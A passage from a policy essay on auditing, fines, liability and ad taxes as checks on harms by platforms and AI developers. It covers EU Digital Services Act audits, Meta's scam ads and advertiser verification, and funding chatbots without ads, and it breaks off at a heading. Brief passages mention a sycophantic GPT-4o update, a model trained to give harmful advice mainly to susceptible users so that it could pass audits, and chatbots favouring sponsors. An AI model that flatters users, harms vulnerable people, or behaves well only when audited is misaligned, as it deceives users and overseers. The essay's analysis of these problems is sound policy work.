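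Auditors also let platforms define their own duties. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not offer legal interpretations, so it relied on Meta's definitions where the law was vague. For instance, the law requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post illegal content. Facebook defines this as seven or more violations in a year, and at the seventh it blocks the user in the affected region for 24 hours. An auditor who accepts that definition can check only whether Facebook follows it.

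Police in Singapore once sent Meta 146 examples of scams. Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's rules and that the rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to Reuters articles reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes. An auditor who measured Meta against its own rules would have approved of its decision not to act on most of the scams.

Holznagel found little sign of thorough testing either. EY described inspecting one submission to check whether Facebook confirms that it has received a complaint. Large platforms must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling users. Campaign groups complained that the setting for this feed on Facebook and Instagram did not stay on, but EY did not mention the problem.

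The most serious gap concerns the ranking systems that determine what people see. In its audit of YouTube, EY said it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the company's algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn. EY did check that YouTube's public description of its recommendation system matched the code. This check would expose a false description, but not whether YouTube had rejected a safer design because it reduced viewing time.

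Auditors had some excuse in the first year because the duties were new, nobody had agreed how to measure systemic risk, and an auditor whose opinion the Commission later contradicted might have faced a lawsuit. But inconsistent standards also affected narrower duties. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors examined eight platforms' rules for labelling influencers' ads. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors interpreted the duty differently and some checked much less carefully than others.

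### X changes its auditor

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first year, was stricter. It gave X negative opinions on systemic risk even though the Commission was already investigating. For example, X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but show them to fewer people. FTI faulted X for treating this policy only as a way to reduce risk, when it could also create risk. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently.

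X then hired the accounting firm BDO, which belongs to the industry group that had advised auditors to withhold opinions during investigations. BDO withheld its opinions, reaching no conclusion where FTI had found violations. Albert notes that only X and AliExpress, of the 19 platforms with two rounds of reports, had changed auditors.

Some EU laws require companies to change auditors so that the auditors don't grow too close to their clients, so a change is not suspicious in itself. X gave no public reason that establishes its motive. But Article 37 let X replace a critical auditor with one likely to say less. The random assignment of auditors in Gujarat had made this impossible.

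Some auditors keep their clients after criticising them. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI found Pornhub's protection of minors inadequate for the second year running. Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, saying that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument. Its honest audit had not changed the company's behaviour, and any further pressure had to come from the Commission, which can impose fines.

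### How Meta cleaned up its search results in Japan

Even an auditor with no financial ties can be misled if the company knows what the auditor will measure. Reuters described such a case on December 31, 2025, again based on Meta's internal documents. In 2024, Japanese officials were angry about Facebook and Instagram ads that used celebrities' faces to promote fake investments. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity.

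Meta knew that officials looked for scams in its Ad Library, a website where anyone can search its ads. Staff worked out which celebrities' names and other keywords people in Japan used most to find scam ads there. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make such ads hard for regulators, investigators and journalists to find. The searches soon turned up almost no scams, and Japan did not require Meta to verify all its advertisers. Meta then added the method to a plan for dealing with regulators in other countries.

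Meta's spokesman replied that there was nothing misleading about removing scam ads. He said Meta deleted them from its platforms as well as the library, and fewer scams in the library meant fewer on Facebook and Instagram. He is right that each deletion protected people, and searching for common scams is a reasonable way to find them. The dispute is about how much can be inferred from the results about ads nobody searched for.

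Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the usual searches find 300 of them. If Meta deletes those 300, the searches will find none, but the true number will have fallen by only 3%. An auditor could avoid this problem by randomly sampling the ads that people saw. If 5% of those ads were scams, a sample of 2,000 would contain about 100. To bring that down to 50, Meta would have to halve the share of scams among all the ads it showed, because it could not know which ones the auditor would pick. The unannounced measurements in Gujarat worked for much the same reason.

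### What an auditor needs from an AI developer

Some auditors work without a company's permission or money. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for identifying a person's gender from a photograph. It made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test some months later for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two more companies.

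| Company | In the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies whose failures had become public improved greatly, while the other two still had high error rates. But both audits used the same photographs, so a company could have improved more on that kind of picture than on others. Fixing the problem also cost these companies little, since their customers wanted accurate software. Publicity may have less effect when a safeguard reduces revenue.

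*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that outside auditors need more support because companies can deny them access or threaten to sue. It proposes a body to accredit and oversee auditors, legal protection for their work, and a national system for reporting harm caused by AI, which would help auditors decide what to examine.

Chatbots are harder to test than software that labels photographs, because they can fail in many more ways. If an auditor tries 3,000 random conversations and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At a billion conversations a day, that would be a million failures daily. The model that Williams and colleagues trained, which gave harmful advice mainly to susceptible users, could have passed such a test if the auditor's conversations lacked the cues that a user was susceptible.

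Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than send a model questions. With access to its weights and internal calculations, they can search for failures much more efficiently. They can also retrain a copy to see whether the model has dangerous abilities that it normally refuses to use. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have what they call "outside-the-box" information, such as training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

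Access to a company's test results, internal messages and staff would be the most useful for judging commercial pressure. The weights of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update could have helped an auditor find the flattery, but to learn why OpenAI launched the update, the auditor would have needed to read those records and interview staff.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has proposed audits that would go this far. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit in January 2026 to develop auditing standards, not to carry out audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he wrote with colleagues, recommends that auditors examine the products a company sells, how it makes safety decisions, and how it uses AI internally. The paper includes addiction to AI among the risks.

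Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels", based on how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest resembles the limited outside tests that some companies already allow. The highest would be rigorous enough for rival countries to rely on when checking compliance with a treaty. They suggest the lowest level as a minimum for all developers of the most advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They expect some of the demand for audits to come from insurers, investors and business customers, who may want proof of safety even if no law requires it.

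A few organisations already test models before release. One of them, the nonprofit METR, measures how well AI agents can work on their own. It does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it has no fee to protect by being lenient, though it has accepted free use of their models. But METR still depends on the companies for access, so a company that dislikes its findings could give it less time with the next model or less access to it.

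### What the law requires of AI developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, doesn't require an independent audit. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks that covers how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required an audit every year.

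New York's RAISE Act, the safety law that Alex Bores sponsored, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. That office could provide independent checks, but the law doesn't charge it with assigning auditors.

The EU goes further. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, although Meta refused. Under the code, a developer must have qualified outsiders evaluate a model unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none. The developer chooses the evaluators. Since August 2026, however, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models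 itself or appoint independent experts, who could repeat a developer's tests much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

ChatGPT's search function will also come under the Digital Services Act's audit rules, because the Commission designated it a very large search engine on August 31, 2026. The duties begin four months after designation, so no audit has appeared yet. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that 159.1 million people in the EU use the search function, and that they are only some of ChatGPT's users. The audits may not cover conversations that involve no search, including many of the personal ones in which sycophancy does the most harm.

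| Scheme | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Access | What becomes public | Consequences of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A common fund | Visits and measurements at the plant | Reports go to the regulator | Warnings, closure or loss of power |
| Digital Services Act | The platform | The platform | All relevant data | The report, without sensitive details | The platform must act or explain; the Commission can fine it |
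| EU code of practice for AI | The developer | Usually the developer | Enough to evaluate the model | At most a summary | The Commission can demand changes or fine the developer |
| California and New York AI laws | The developer, if it wants one | Usually the developer | Up to the developer | Whether and how outsiders took part | None for the result itself, only for breaking the law's own rules |

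Rules like these can also fail because companies decide for themselves whether they apply. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to publish an independent bias audit if they use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The rest may have broken the law or may have concluded that their software doesn't influence decisions enough for the law to apply, and outsiders can't tell which.

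### Cost, secrecy and a shortage of experts

Audits can be worth their cost, though companies object to the expense. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system in Gujarat cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300. Auditing a large platform costs far more, but the platform's failures also do far more harm. The EU already charges very large platforms a yearly supervision fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide profit. Meta's maximum fee would have been about $31 million, based on its 2024 profit. Lawmakers could collect money for auditors in the same way and have a regulator assign the auditors. A company could also put the money into a trust and give up the right to take it back, as Meta did for its Oversight Board.

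Delaying a launch for an audit may cost an AI developer more than the auditor's fee. Companies update their chatbots so often that a full audit of every version would be impractical. An auditor could instead examine the launch process once a year and then check a few launches chosen at random, including the test results that managers saw.

Companies have a stronger case for secrecy when an auditor needs a model's weights, because a thief who copied the weights would have the whole product. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the company's own computers, or giving them software that tests the weights without allowing them to be copied. Contracts and the threat of prosecution already deter financial auditors from selling their clients' secrets. Companies have less reason to keep audit results secret, since they can publish how often a chatbot flatters people without revealing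 how it works.

The shortage of experts is harder to solve. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act, and many people who understand the most advanced models work, or used to work, for the companies that build them. Random assignment can still help when there are few auditors, because its main benefit is that the client can't dismiss them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years at a time in complicated industries, so they don't have to learn a new client's business every year. Public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute could also repeat a sample of the private auditors' tests.

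Repeating a test works only if it measures something definite. In Gujarat, two people could measure the same chimney and compare results, which made it possible to pay auditors for accuracy. Two auditors could likewise measure the share of scams in a random sample of ads, or how often a chatbot recommends a sponsor. Auditors do not yet have a comparable way to determine whether a ranking system has made a country more divided, or whether a lonely person would be better off talking to a chatbot less.

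## Fines, liability and taxes that make harm expensive

An audit changes a company's behaviour only if a bad result costs it something. In Gujarat, factories slightly over the pollution limit had little reason to clean up, because the regulator seldom punished small violations. Fines, damages and taxes add that cost directly.

### How large a penalty has to be

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A penalty deters someone who cares only about money if

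chance of the penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the harm

A fine equal to the gain is too small to deter a company unless the company is certain to pay it. Suppose a company earns an extra $50 million a year by leaving out a safeguard, regulators take four years to reach a decision, and they penalise 40% of the companies that do this. The fine would have to exceed $500 million ($50 million × 4 ÷ 0.4). A fine of $200 million would take back everything this company gained, but the next company could still expect to profit from leaving out the safeguard, because it would have only a 40% chance of being fined.

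Delay weakens a penalty further. To a company that discounts future money at 10% a year, a $500 million fine due in four years is equivalent to paying about $340 million today. The managers who made the decision may also have left by then.

### Taiwan makes Meta check its advertisers

Meta's documents on advertiser verification contain an unusually clear test of this theory. Verification means checking the identity of whoever buys an ad before it runs. Without it, a banned scammer can return under a new name within minutes.

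According to the Reuters articles that the Pulitzer Prizes reprinted, Meta's staff knew that advertiser verification reduces scams and thought they could introduce it in any country in less than six weeks. But they estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of total revenue ($7.9 billion a year at 2024 revenue) lost from advertisers who failed or avoided the check. Managers also feared losing income from a badge that includes an identity check, which Meta sells to businesses for up to $349.99 a month. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where a law required it. Google began verifying all its advertisers in 2020 and had reached more than 90% of them by 2025, so a company of that size could evidently bear the cost.

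Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that made platforms verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for more time and got it, but did not satisfy the regulators. In 2024 they demanded verification of every advertiser and said they would fine Meta $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to comply before the deadline.

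Meta estimated that ads breaking its rules against false advertising and banned products earned it $342 million a year in Taiwan, or 18% of its ad sales there. At $180,000 per fine, 1,900 fines a year, or about five a day, would have cancelled all of that income. The fine could deter scam ads even if Taiwan caught very few of them. If a typical scam ad earned Meta $500 (an invented figure), Taiwan would need to catch just over one in 360.

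Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 in 2025 for four violations. The total could be small because the threat of fines deterred other violations, or because regulators failed to detect them.

Under per-ad fines on this scale, a platform that risks $180,000 over an ad worth $500 will turn away any advertiser it doubts, including honest ones whose documents are not in order. It may also leave the market. After Canada passed a law to make platforms pay for news, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there in 2023.

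### Two estimates of the effect

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said that investment scam ads fell by 96% and impersonation scam ads by 94%. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it, such as Taiwan and Singapore.

Meta estimated the immediate effect of verification on scam ads in general, while the ministry reported what happened to two types of scam over about a year. In that time, Taiwan also began scanning Meta's ads with its own AI system, opened a website for reporting fraud and worked with private companies to detect it, so the ministry's figures can't show how much verification achieved alone.

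Both figures could be right even without those other measures. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 scam ads promote fake investments. If these fall by 96% and the rest stay the same, 712 scam ads remain, an overall drop of 29%. Both sides also had a reason to favor their own numbers, since the ministry was defending its law and Meta was arguing that verification is "not a silver bullet".

### Scams move to other countries

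Many scammers advertise in several countries at once. Suppose one gives Meta a $10,000 budget, $2,000 of which would have gone to ads in Taiwan. If Meta blocks the ads there because the buyer is unverified, its system spends the $2,000 showing them more often in the other countries. A March 2025 document confirmed that revenue from blocked ads in Taiwan was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and said that the harm would move too.

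The world therefore benefited less than Taiwan did, and Meta lost less than the $342 million by complying. Staff concluded that unless Meta enforced verification globally, it would mostly move scams to other countries. They prepared a briefing for Mark Zuckerberg warning that regulators in those countries would probably crack down too. Reuters could not establish whether he saw it.

That prospect nearly changed Meta's policy. In November 2024 strategy staff suggested that the company set a goal of verifying everyone, partly so that it could choose its own timetable and definitions. They planned to announce this in the first half of 2025, postponed it, then cancelled it after Meta's leaders changed their minds.

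### Meta's plan for delaying such laws

Meta instead followed the "general global playbook" in its documents. About a year before it expects a country to require advertiser verification, Meta offers a voluntary scheme and asks for time to see how it works. Six months later, it makes verification compulsory for "new and risky" advertisers. If the government still insists on checking everyone, the advice to staff is to keep discussing an extension.

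Lobbying that delays a verification law can save Meta money even if the law eventually passes. In a country that supplies 2% of Meta's revenue, verification might cost the company up to $158 million a year at 2024 sales, minus whatever it recouped elsewhere. Delaying the law by a year would save Meta that amount.

Hong Kong's financial regulators considered stricter rules in 2025 but settled for a voluntary "anti-scam charter", which Meta's staff had helped draft. A Meta lobbyist told colleagues that the final wording required no new commitments or product development. The regulators told Reuters that verification is only one way to protect investors and that they had no power to impose it themselves.

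Meta's spokesman denied that the company had tried to stall or weaken regulation. He said its work with regulators was part of a broader effort against scams, and that 70% of its revenue now came from verified advertisers, compared with 55% in the documents for 2024. A voluntary trial can be a sensible way to find out whether a rule works, but the documents present this one as a way to gain time, and Meta had already run its own tests.

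### Fines under the Digital Services Act

The EU has a larger market than Taiwan, so platforms find its threats harder to ignore. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) describes how the European Commission requests information, opens an investigation, issues preliminary findings and then makes a final decision, which can carry a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A platform can avoid a fine by agreeing to binding changes before that decision.

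The Commission has imposed at least three fines so far.

| Platform | Fine | Main reason | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, December 2025 | €120 million | Misleading "blue checkmarks" and poor access to data, including data on ads | 8% of X's 2025 ad revenue |
| Temu, May 2026 | €200 million | Unsafe products | 0.4% of its parent company's 2024 revenue |
| AliExpress, July 2026 | €550 million | Failure to assess and reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products | 0.5% of its parent company's 2025 revenue |

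The fine on X was the smallest in euros and the largest relative to revenue, although X also earns money from subscriptions and data. According to Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, the Commission blamed the paid checkmarks for exposing users to scams, including impersonation. The AliExpress fine, announced in the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), is the largest under the act, according to Corder (2026). It is still small beside the €122 billion revenue of its parent company, Alibaba, reported in Startmag's *Why the EU is punishing the Chinese AliExpress with a huge fine*. AliExpress said it would appeal, according to DW.

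Meta has not yet paid a fine under the act. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201 billion for 2025, so the maximum fine for its scam ads would be about $12.1 billion. A fine equal to the same share of revenue as Alibaba's would be only about $900 million, close to the $1 billion that Meta's staff had already expected to pay. A fine that a company already expects will not change what it does, so the Commission would have to fine Meta a much larger share of its revenue than it has fined other companies so far.

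The Commission opened its case in April 2024 and took 31 months to reach preliminary findings. If Europe accounts for about a quarter of the $7 billion a year that Meta earned from its riskiest scam ads, those ads brought in roughly $4.5 billion there during that time. Honest ads would have replaced much of that money, so Meta's actual gain was smaller, and a fine of several billion dollars could exceed it.

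The Commission can also charge a company that ignores a final decision up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, a less noticed power that may matter more. For Meta that would be about $27.5 million a day, or $10 billion a year, until it complied.

The Commission also wants more than fines. Its preliminary findings against Meta suggest advertiser verification as a remedy, as the European Commission explained on December 3. If Meta verified advertisers across the EU, scams would have fewer countries to move to. *Brussels charges Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that three days earlier the Commission had accepted Meta's separate commitments on reporting illegal content. Temu has also moved towards compliance since its fine. The Commission backed its action plan in October, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its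 action plan* (2026).

### Making platforms pay for victims' losses

Regulators set fines according to what they think a violation deserves, while liability for damages rises with the harm. If every victim could recover every loss from the platform, the externality would disappear because the company would bear the full cost of the harm it caused.

One internal Meta analysis estimated that proposed European and British rules on users' scam losses could cost the company up to $9.3 billion, about nine times the fines its staff expected. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a limited version of such rules for payment fraud. Banks would repay certain victims, and a platform would have to reimburse the banks if it had failed to remove fraudulent content that someone had reported to it. Ignoring a user's report could therefore cost a platform money.

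Courts can also make harm expensive without new legislation. A German court ruled in September 2026 that Meta can be liable for other people's fake ads, and ordered it to remove them and pay damages, according to The News International's *Meta hit by German court ruling over fake ads* (2026). The main plaintiffs were a financial website and its founder, whose name and image the scammers had used. A business like this has the money and motive to sue, but someone who has lost $300 to a fake shop usually does not. When a false rumour divides a town, it is hard to say who the plaintiff would be.

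### American juries and addictive design

To get around Section 230, lawyers have started to sue platforms over their design instead of what users post. They argue that features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and frequent notifications are product defects. Juries began hearing this argument in 2026.

In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman, known in court as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The jury awarded $6 million, half of it as punishment, and Meta's share was $4.2 million. Both companies said they would appeal.

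Meta earns $4.2 million in less than ten minutes, but the court had chosen this case as a test to help both sides judge what thousands of similar claims might be worth. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won the same amount from Meta, it would owe $8.4 billion. Many would not win, because each has to show that the app's design, rather than something else in a troubled childhood, caused the injury.

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about how safe its apps were for children. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too. A judge issued further findings and court orders in August.

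The later settlement with the US government, worth up to $17.1 billion, could cost Meta more than the largest possible EU fine for scam ads. It also included the two-hour daily limit for teenagers, a safeguard that directly reduces engagement. The verdicts had made another loss in court seem more plausible, but we can't tell from the settlement alone how much they contributed to it.

### Suits over chatbots

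People who sue a chatbot's maker have one advantage over those who sue a social network, because the company's own model generated the text. In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, alleging that one of them caused his suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms.

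Two months before the settlement, Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This was a costly safeguard for a company popular with teenagers. The company was also under pressure from regulators and bad publicity, so the lawsuits were probably not the only cause.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had got around its protections. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the suit. Seven more suits followed that November. The Raine case was still pending in early 2026.

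Proving that a chatbot caused harm is even harder than proving that social media did, since people may seek out a chatbot because they are already unwell. But the company has a complete record of what its chatbot wrote, and lawyers can obtain internal messages about a launch, which voluntary auditors rarely see.

### The FTC and an attempt to stop development

The FTC began a consumer protection investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). In late October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and sent similar demands to people at other companies, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation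 could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

The FTC's power to fine is weaker than its power to investigate. It can usually seek civil penalties only when a company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order, so a first deceptive claim about safety may lead only to an order to stop. A second offence can be expensive, as when Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order. Even then, its share price rose on news of the penalty, because investors had expected it.

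On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced AI models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) lists the defendants as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. In the suit, which is at its earliest stage, the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

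The plaintiffs want a prohibition, which the companies could not weigh against their profits as they could a fine. The case will be hard to win because since 2004 California has required private plaintiffs under its unfair competition law to have lost money or property, and most of the harm in this case lies in the future. The use of executives' warnings could also discourage candour about danger, because lawyers will advise executives to say less if their words become evidence against the company.

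### The case for taxing digital ads

Fines and lawsuits require someone to prove a violation. Some economists would instead tax advertising revenue to make the business model less attractive.

The Nobel-winning economist Paul Romer proposed a tax on revenue from targeted digital ads in *A Tax That Could Fix Big Tech* (2019). The rate would rise with a company's size, which would discourage mergers and give the largest companies a reason to split up. A company could avoid the tax by selling ad-free subscriptions. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, also Nobel-winning economists, proposed a flat 50% tax on digital ad revenue above $500 million a year in *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (2024). They hope companies would then collect less data and try less hard to hold people's attention, and that new companies with other business models would find it easier to compete.

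Meta would have owed about $98 billion on its 2025 ad sales, more than its operating profit of about $83 billion. OpenAI would owe $1.25 billion on $3 billion in annual ad sales. A smaller chatbot company with $400 million in ad sales would owe nothing.

A tax on ad revenue has to be high enough to make another business model more profitable. Suppose a company can earn $100 million from ads or $70 million from subscriptions. A 10% tax leaves it with $90 million from ads, so it keeps selling them. A 50% tax leaves it with only $50 million, so it switches to subscriptions. Any rate below 30% raises money without changing the company's choice.

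A company that keeps its ads has little reason to run them differently. The feed that earns the most before a 50% tax usually earns the most after it too, because the tax takes the same share of revenue from every feed. The tax makes a safeguard somewhat cheaper, since the company bears only half of the lost revenue. In the invented example near the start, a safeguard cost the company a net 35 in revenue (40 lost, less 5 saved by keeping users and advertisers). The penalties it avoided exceeded the running cost by 5, so the company was 30 worse off. With a 50% tax, it would lose only 17.5 in revenue and be 12.5 worse off. It would still reject the safeguard unless the tax rate exceeded about 86%.

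The tax could even lead companies to remove some safeguards. If a spam filter costs $10 million to run and brings in $15 million of ad revenue by keeping users happy, a 50% tax on that revenue leaves $7.5 million, which is less than the filter costs.

Critics often object that such a tax also falls on harmless ads. This is a good objection, since a bookshop's ad and a swindler's ad would be taxed at the same rate. Supporters can answer that much of the harm comes from the pursuit of attention, which harmless ads also fund. That answer holds for compulsive use and divisive content but not for scams.

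A tax on scam ads alone would be better targeted. Meta's figures of 15 billion high-risk scam ads a day and $7 billion a year in revenue from them imply that it earned about $1.28 for every thousand times it showed one. A levy above that amount would take away all the revenue, and an auditor could use a random sample of ads to estimate how many were scams. Governments would have to agree on what counts as a scam, but fines require that too.

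### Maryland's experience

In 2021 Maryland became the first US state to tax digital advertising, when its legislature overrode the governor's veto. The tax applies to a company's ad sales in the state, at a rate that depends on its worldwide revenue.

| Worldwide annual revenue | Rate on Maryland ad sales |
|---|---|
| $100 million to $1 billion | 2.5% |
| $1 billion to $5 billion | 5% |
| $5 billion to $15 billion | 7.5% |
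| Over $15 billion | 10% |

Under Maryland's tax, a company with $200 billion in worldwide revenue and $500 million in Maryland ad sales owes $50 million. The state expected to raise up to $250 million a year and meant to spend it on schools. Nobody could expect Meta or Google to change its business model at these rates, so Maryland's experience is weak evidence of what a 50% tax would do.

Companies argued that Maryland's tax on digital advertising broke a federal law against discriminatory taxes on internet commerce, because it didn't apply to newspaper or billboard ads. A state judge struck the tax down in 2022, but Maryland's highest court threw out that ruling in 2023 because the companies should have gone through the state's tax process first. The companies then sought refunds in the Maryland Tax Court.

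Maryland had also forbidden companies to pass the tax on to advertisers as a separate fee. A federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that the ban violated free speech, because it stopped companies from telling customers why prices had risen. Google already adds such fees in other countries, including 5% on ads shown in Austria, which has taxed digital ads at that rate since 2020. Advertisers don't necessarily bear the whole cost, because they can lower their bids. An advertiser willing to pay $1.05 for a click will bid only $1.00 if it expects a 5% fee, so Google absorbs part of the tax.

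The United States also puts pressure on national governments, since most of the companies that would pay are American. In June 2025, Canada abandoned a 3% tax on large digital companies two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

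## Changing who pays for AI and who controls the company

Fines and taxes make harmful practices more expensive, but they don't change how a company makes money or who runs it. Other reformers want to replace the revenue that encourages these practices, or to give someone other than the company's executives the power to stop them.

### Hitzig's three proposals

Zoë Hitzig, the economist who resigned from OpenAI when its ads began, thinks companies can keep AI widely available without exploiting what people tell it. In her essay, which DT Next reprinted, she suggests three ways to do so.

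One proposal is to make business customers subsidise everyone else. A property website that uses AI to write listings its employees used to write would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for the public. American phone companies already pay into a fund that keeps service affordable in rural areas and for poor households, and many states add a similar charge to electricity bills.

The surcharge need not be large. OpenAI earns about $3 billion a year from ads and $47 billion from everything else, so a charge of just over 6% on the rest would replace the ad revenue. If businesses supply half of the $47 billion and only they pay, the charge would be about 13%. But the phone fund works because the law makes every phone company contribute. An AI company that added a surcharge alone would lose customers to its rivals, or to open-weight models that businesses can run themselves. The revenue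 that counts towards the phone fund has also shrunk as Americans moved to other services, and by 2025 the charge had risen to more than a third of what remained. A law on AI would have to define business use carefully to avoid the same problem.

Hitzig's second proposal accepts ads but puts conversation data under a board of independent experts and users' representatives. The board would decide which data a company may use to target ads, which policy changes are important, and what the company must tell users. She cites Germany, where large companies such as Siemens and Volkswagen must give workers up to half the seats on their supervisory boards.

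A government can force a company to share power with its workers, as Germany does. But workers with half the board seats still can't outvote the shareholders, because the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who breaks ties. Workers also depend on the company's sales, and their representatives held half the seats at Volkswagen while it cheated on diesel emissions tests. Users who want a free chatbot might likewise tolerate ads that harm other people. ChatGPT's users also have no equivalent of the unions that organise elections for German workers. When Facebook held its last vote on privacy rules, fewer than one user in a thousand took part.

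The third proposal is to put users' data under the control of a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act for them. Members of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, keep their health data in its encrypted storage and approve or refuse each researcher's request to use it. An ethics board elected by the members reviews the requests.

This precedent fits old chats and saved memories better than live conversations. A chatbot company has to process a question to answer it, and it can match an ad to that question without storing anything. ChatGPT also chooses ads all day for people in 89 countries, so it would be impractical for members to decide case by case, and they would have to set general rules in advance.

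### Funding a chatbot without ads

Anthropic already funds its free chatbot from subscriptions and business contracts. Its ad-free pledge, *Claude is a space to think*, gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look for the most likely cause, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic adds that developers don't yet understand well how the goals they give a model turn into behaviour, so advertising incentives could have unpredictable effects.

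Anthropic's business is large enough to show that a leading developer can do without ads. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion. But Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and developers, and Claude has far fewer users than ChatGPT, so Anthropic's success doesn't show that subscriptions could pay for a free service of ChatGPT's size.

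The pledge also doesn't remove the pressure to grow. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. He interprets the company's stock market filing to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own research. Such a company has less reason to flatter users but a strong reason to release powerful models quickly.

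The pledge has gaps as well. It covers people's conversations with Claude, but a travel site that builds its own assistant on Claude could still tell it to favour sponsors, as Wu and colleagues did in their tests. Anthropic also wants Claude to make purchases for people who ask it to. The company promises that users, not advertisers, will start these transactions, but it doesn't rule out taking a commission from the seller.

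The main drawback of relying on subscriptions is that some people can't pay for them. A $20 monthly plan costs $240 a year, roughly 9% of India's GDP per person. Hitzig notes that the most expensive chatbot plans cost $200 to $250 a month. Anthropic offers a free version, discounts for nonprofits and training for teachers in more than 60 countries, and says it may add cheaper plans and regional prices.

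Ads don't yet pay for much access either. If answering a message costs one cent, as in the invented example earlier, OpenAI's ad revenue pays for about five messages per user each week.

### When ads pay for a better free service

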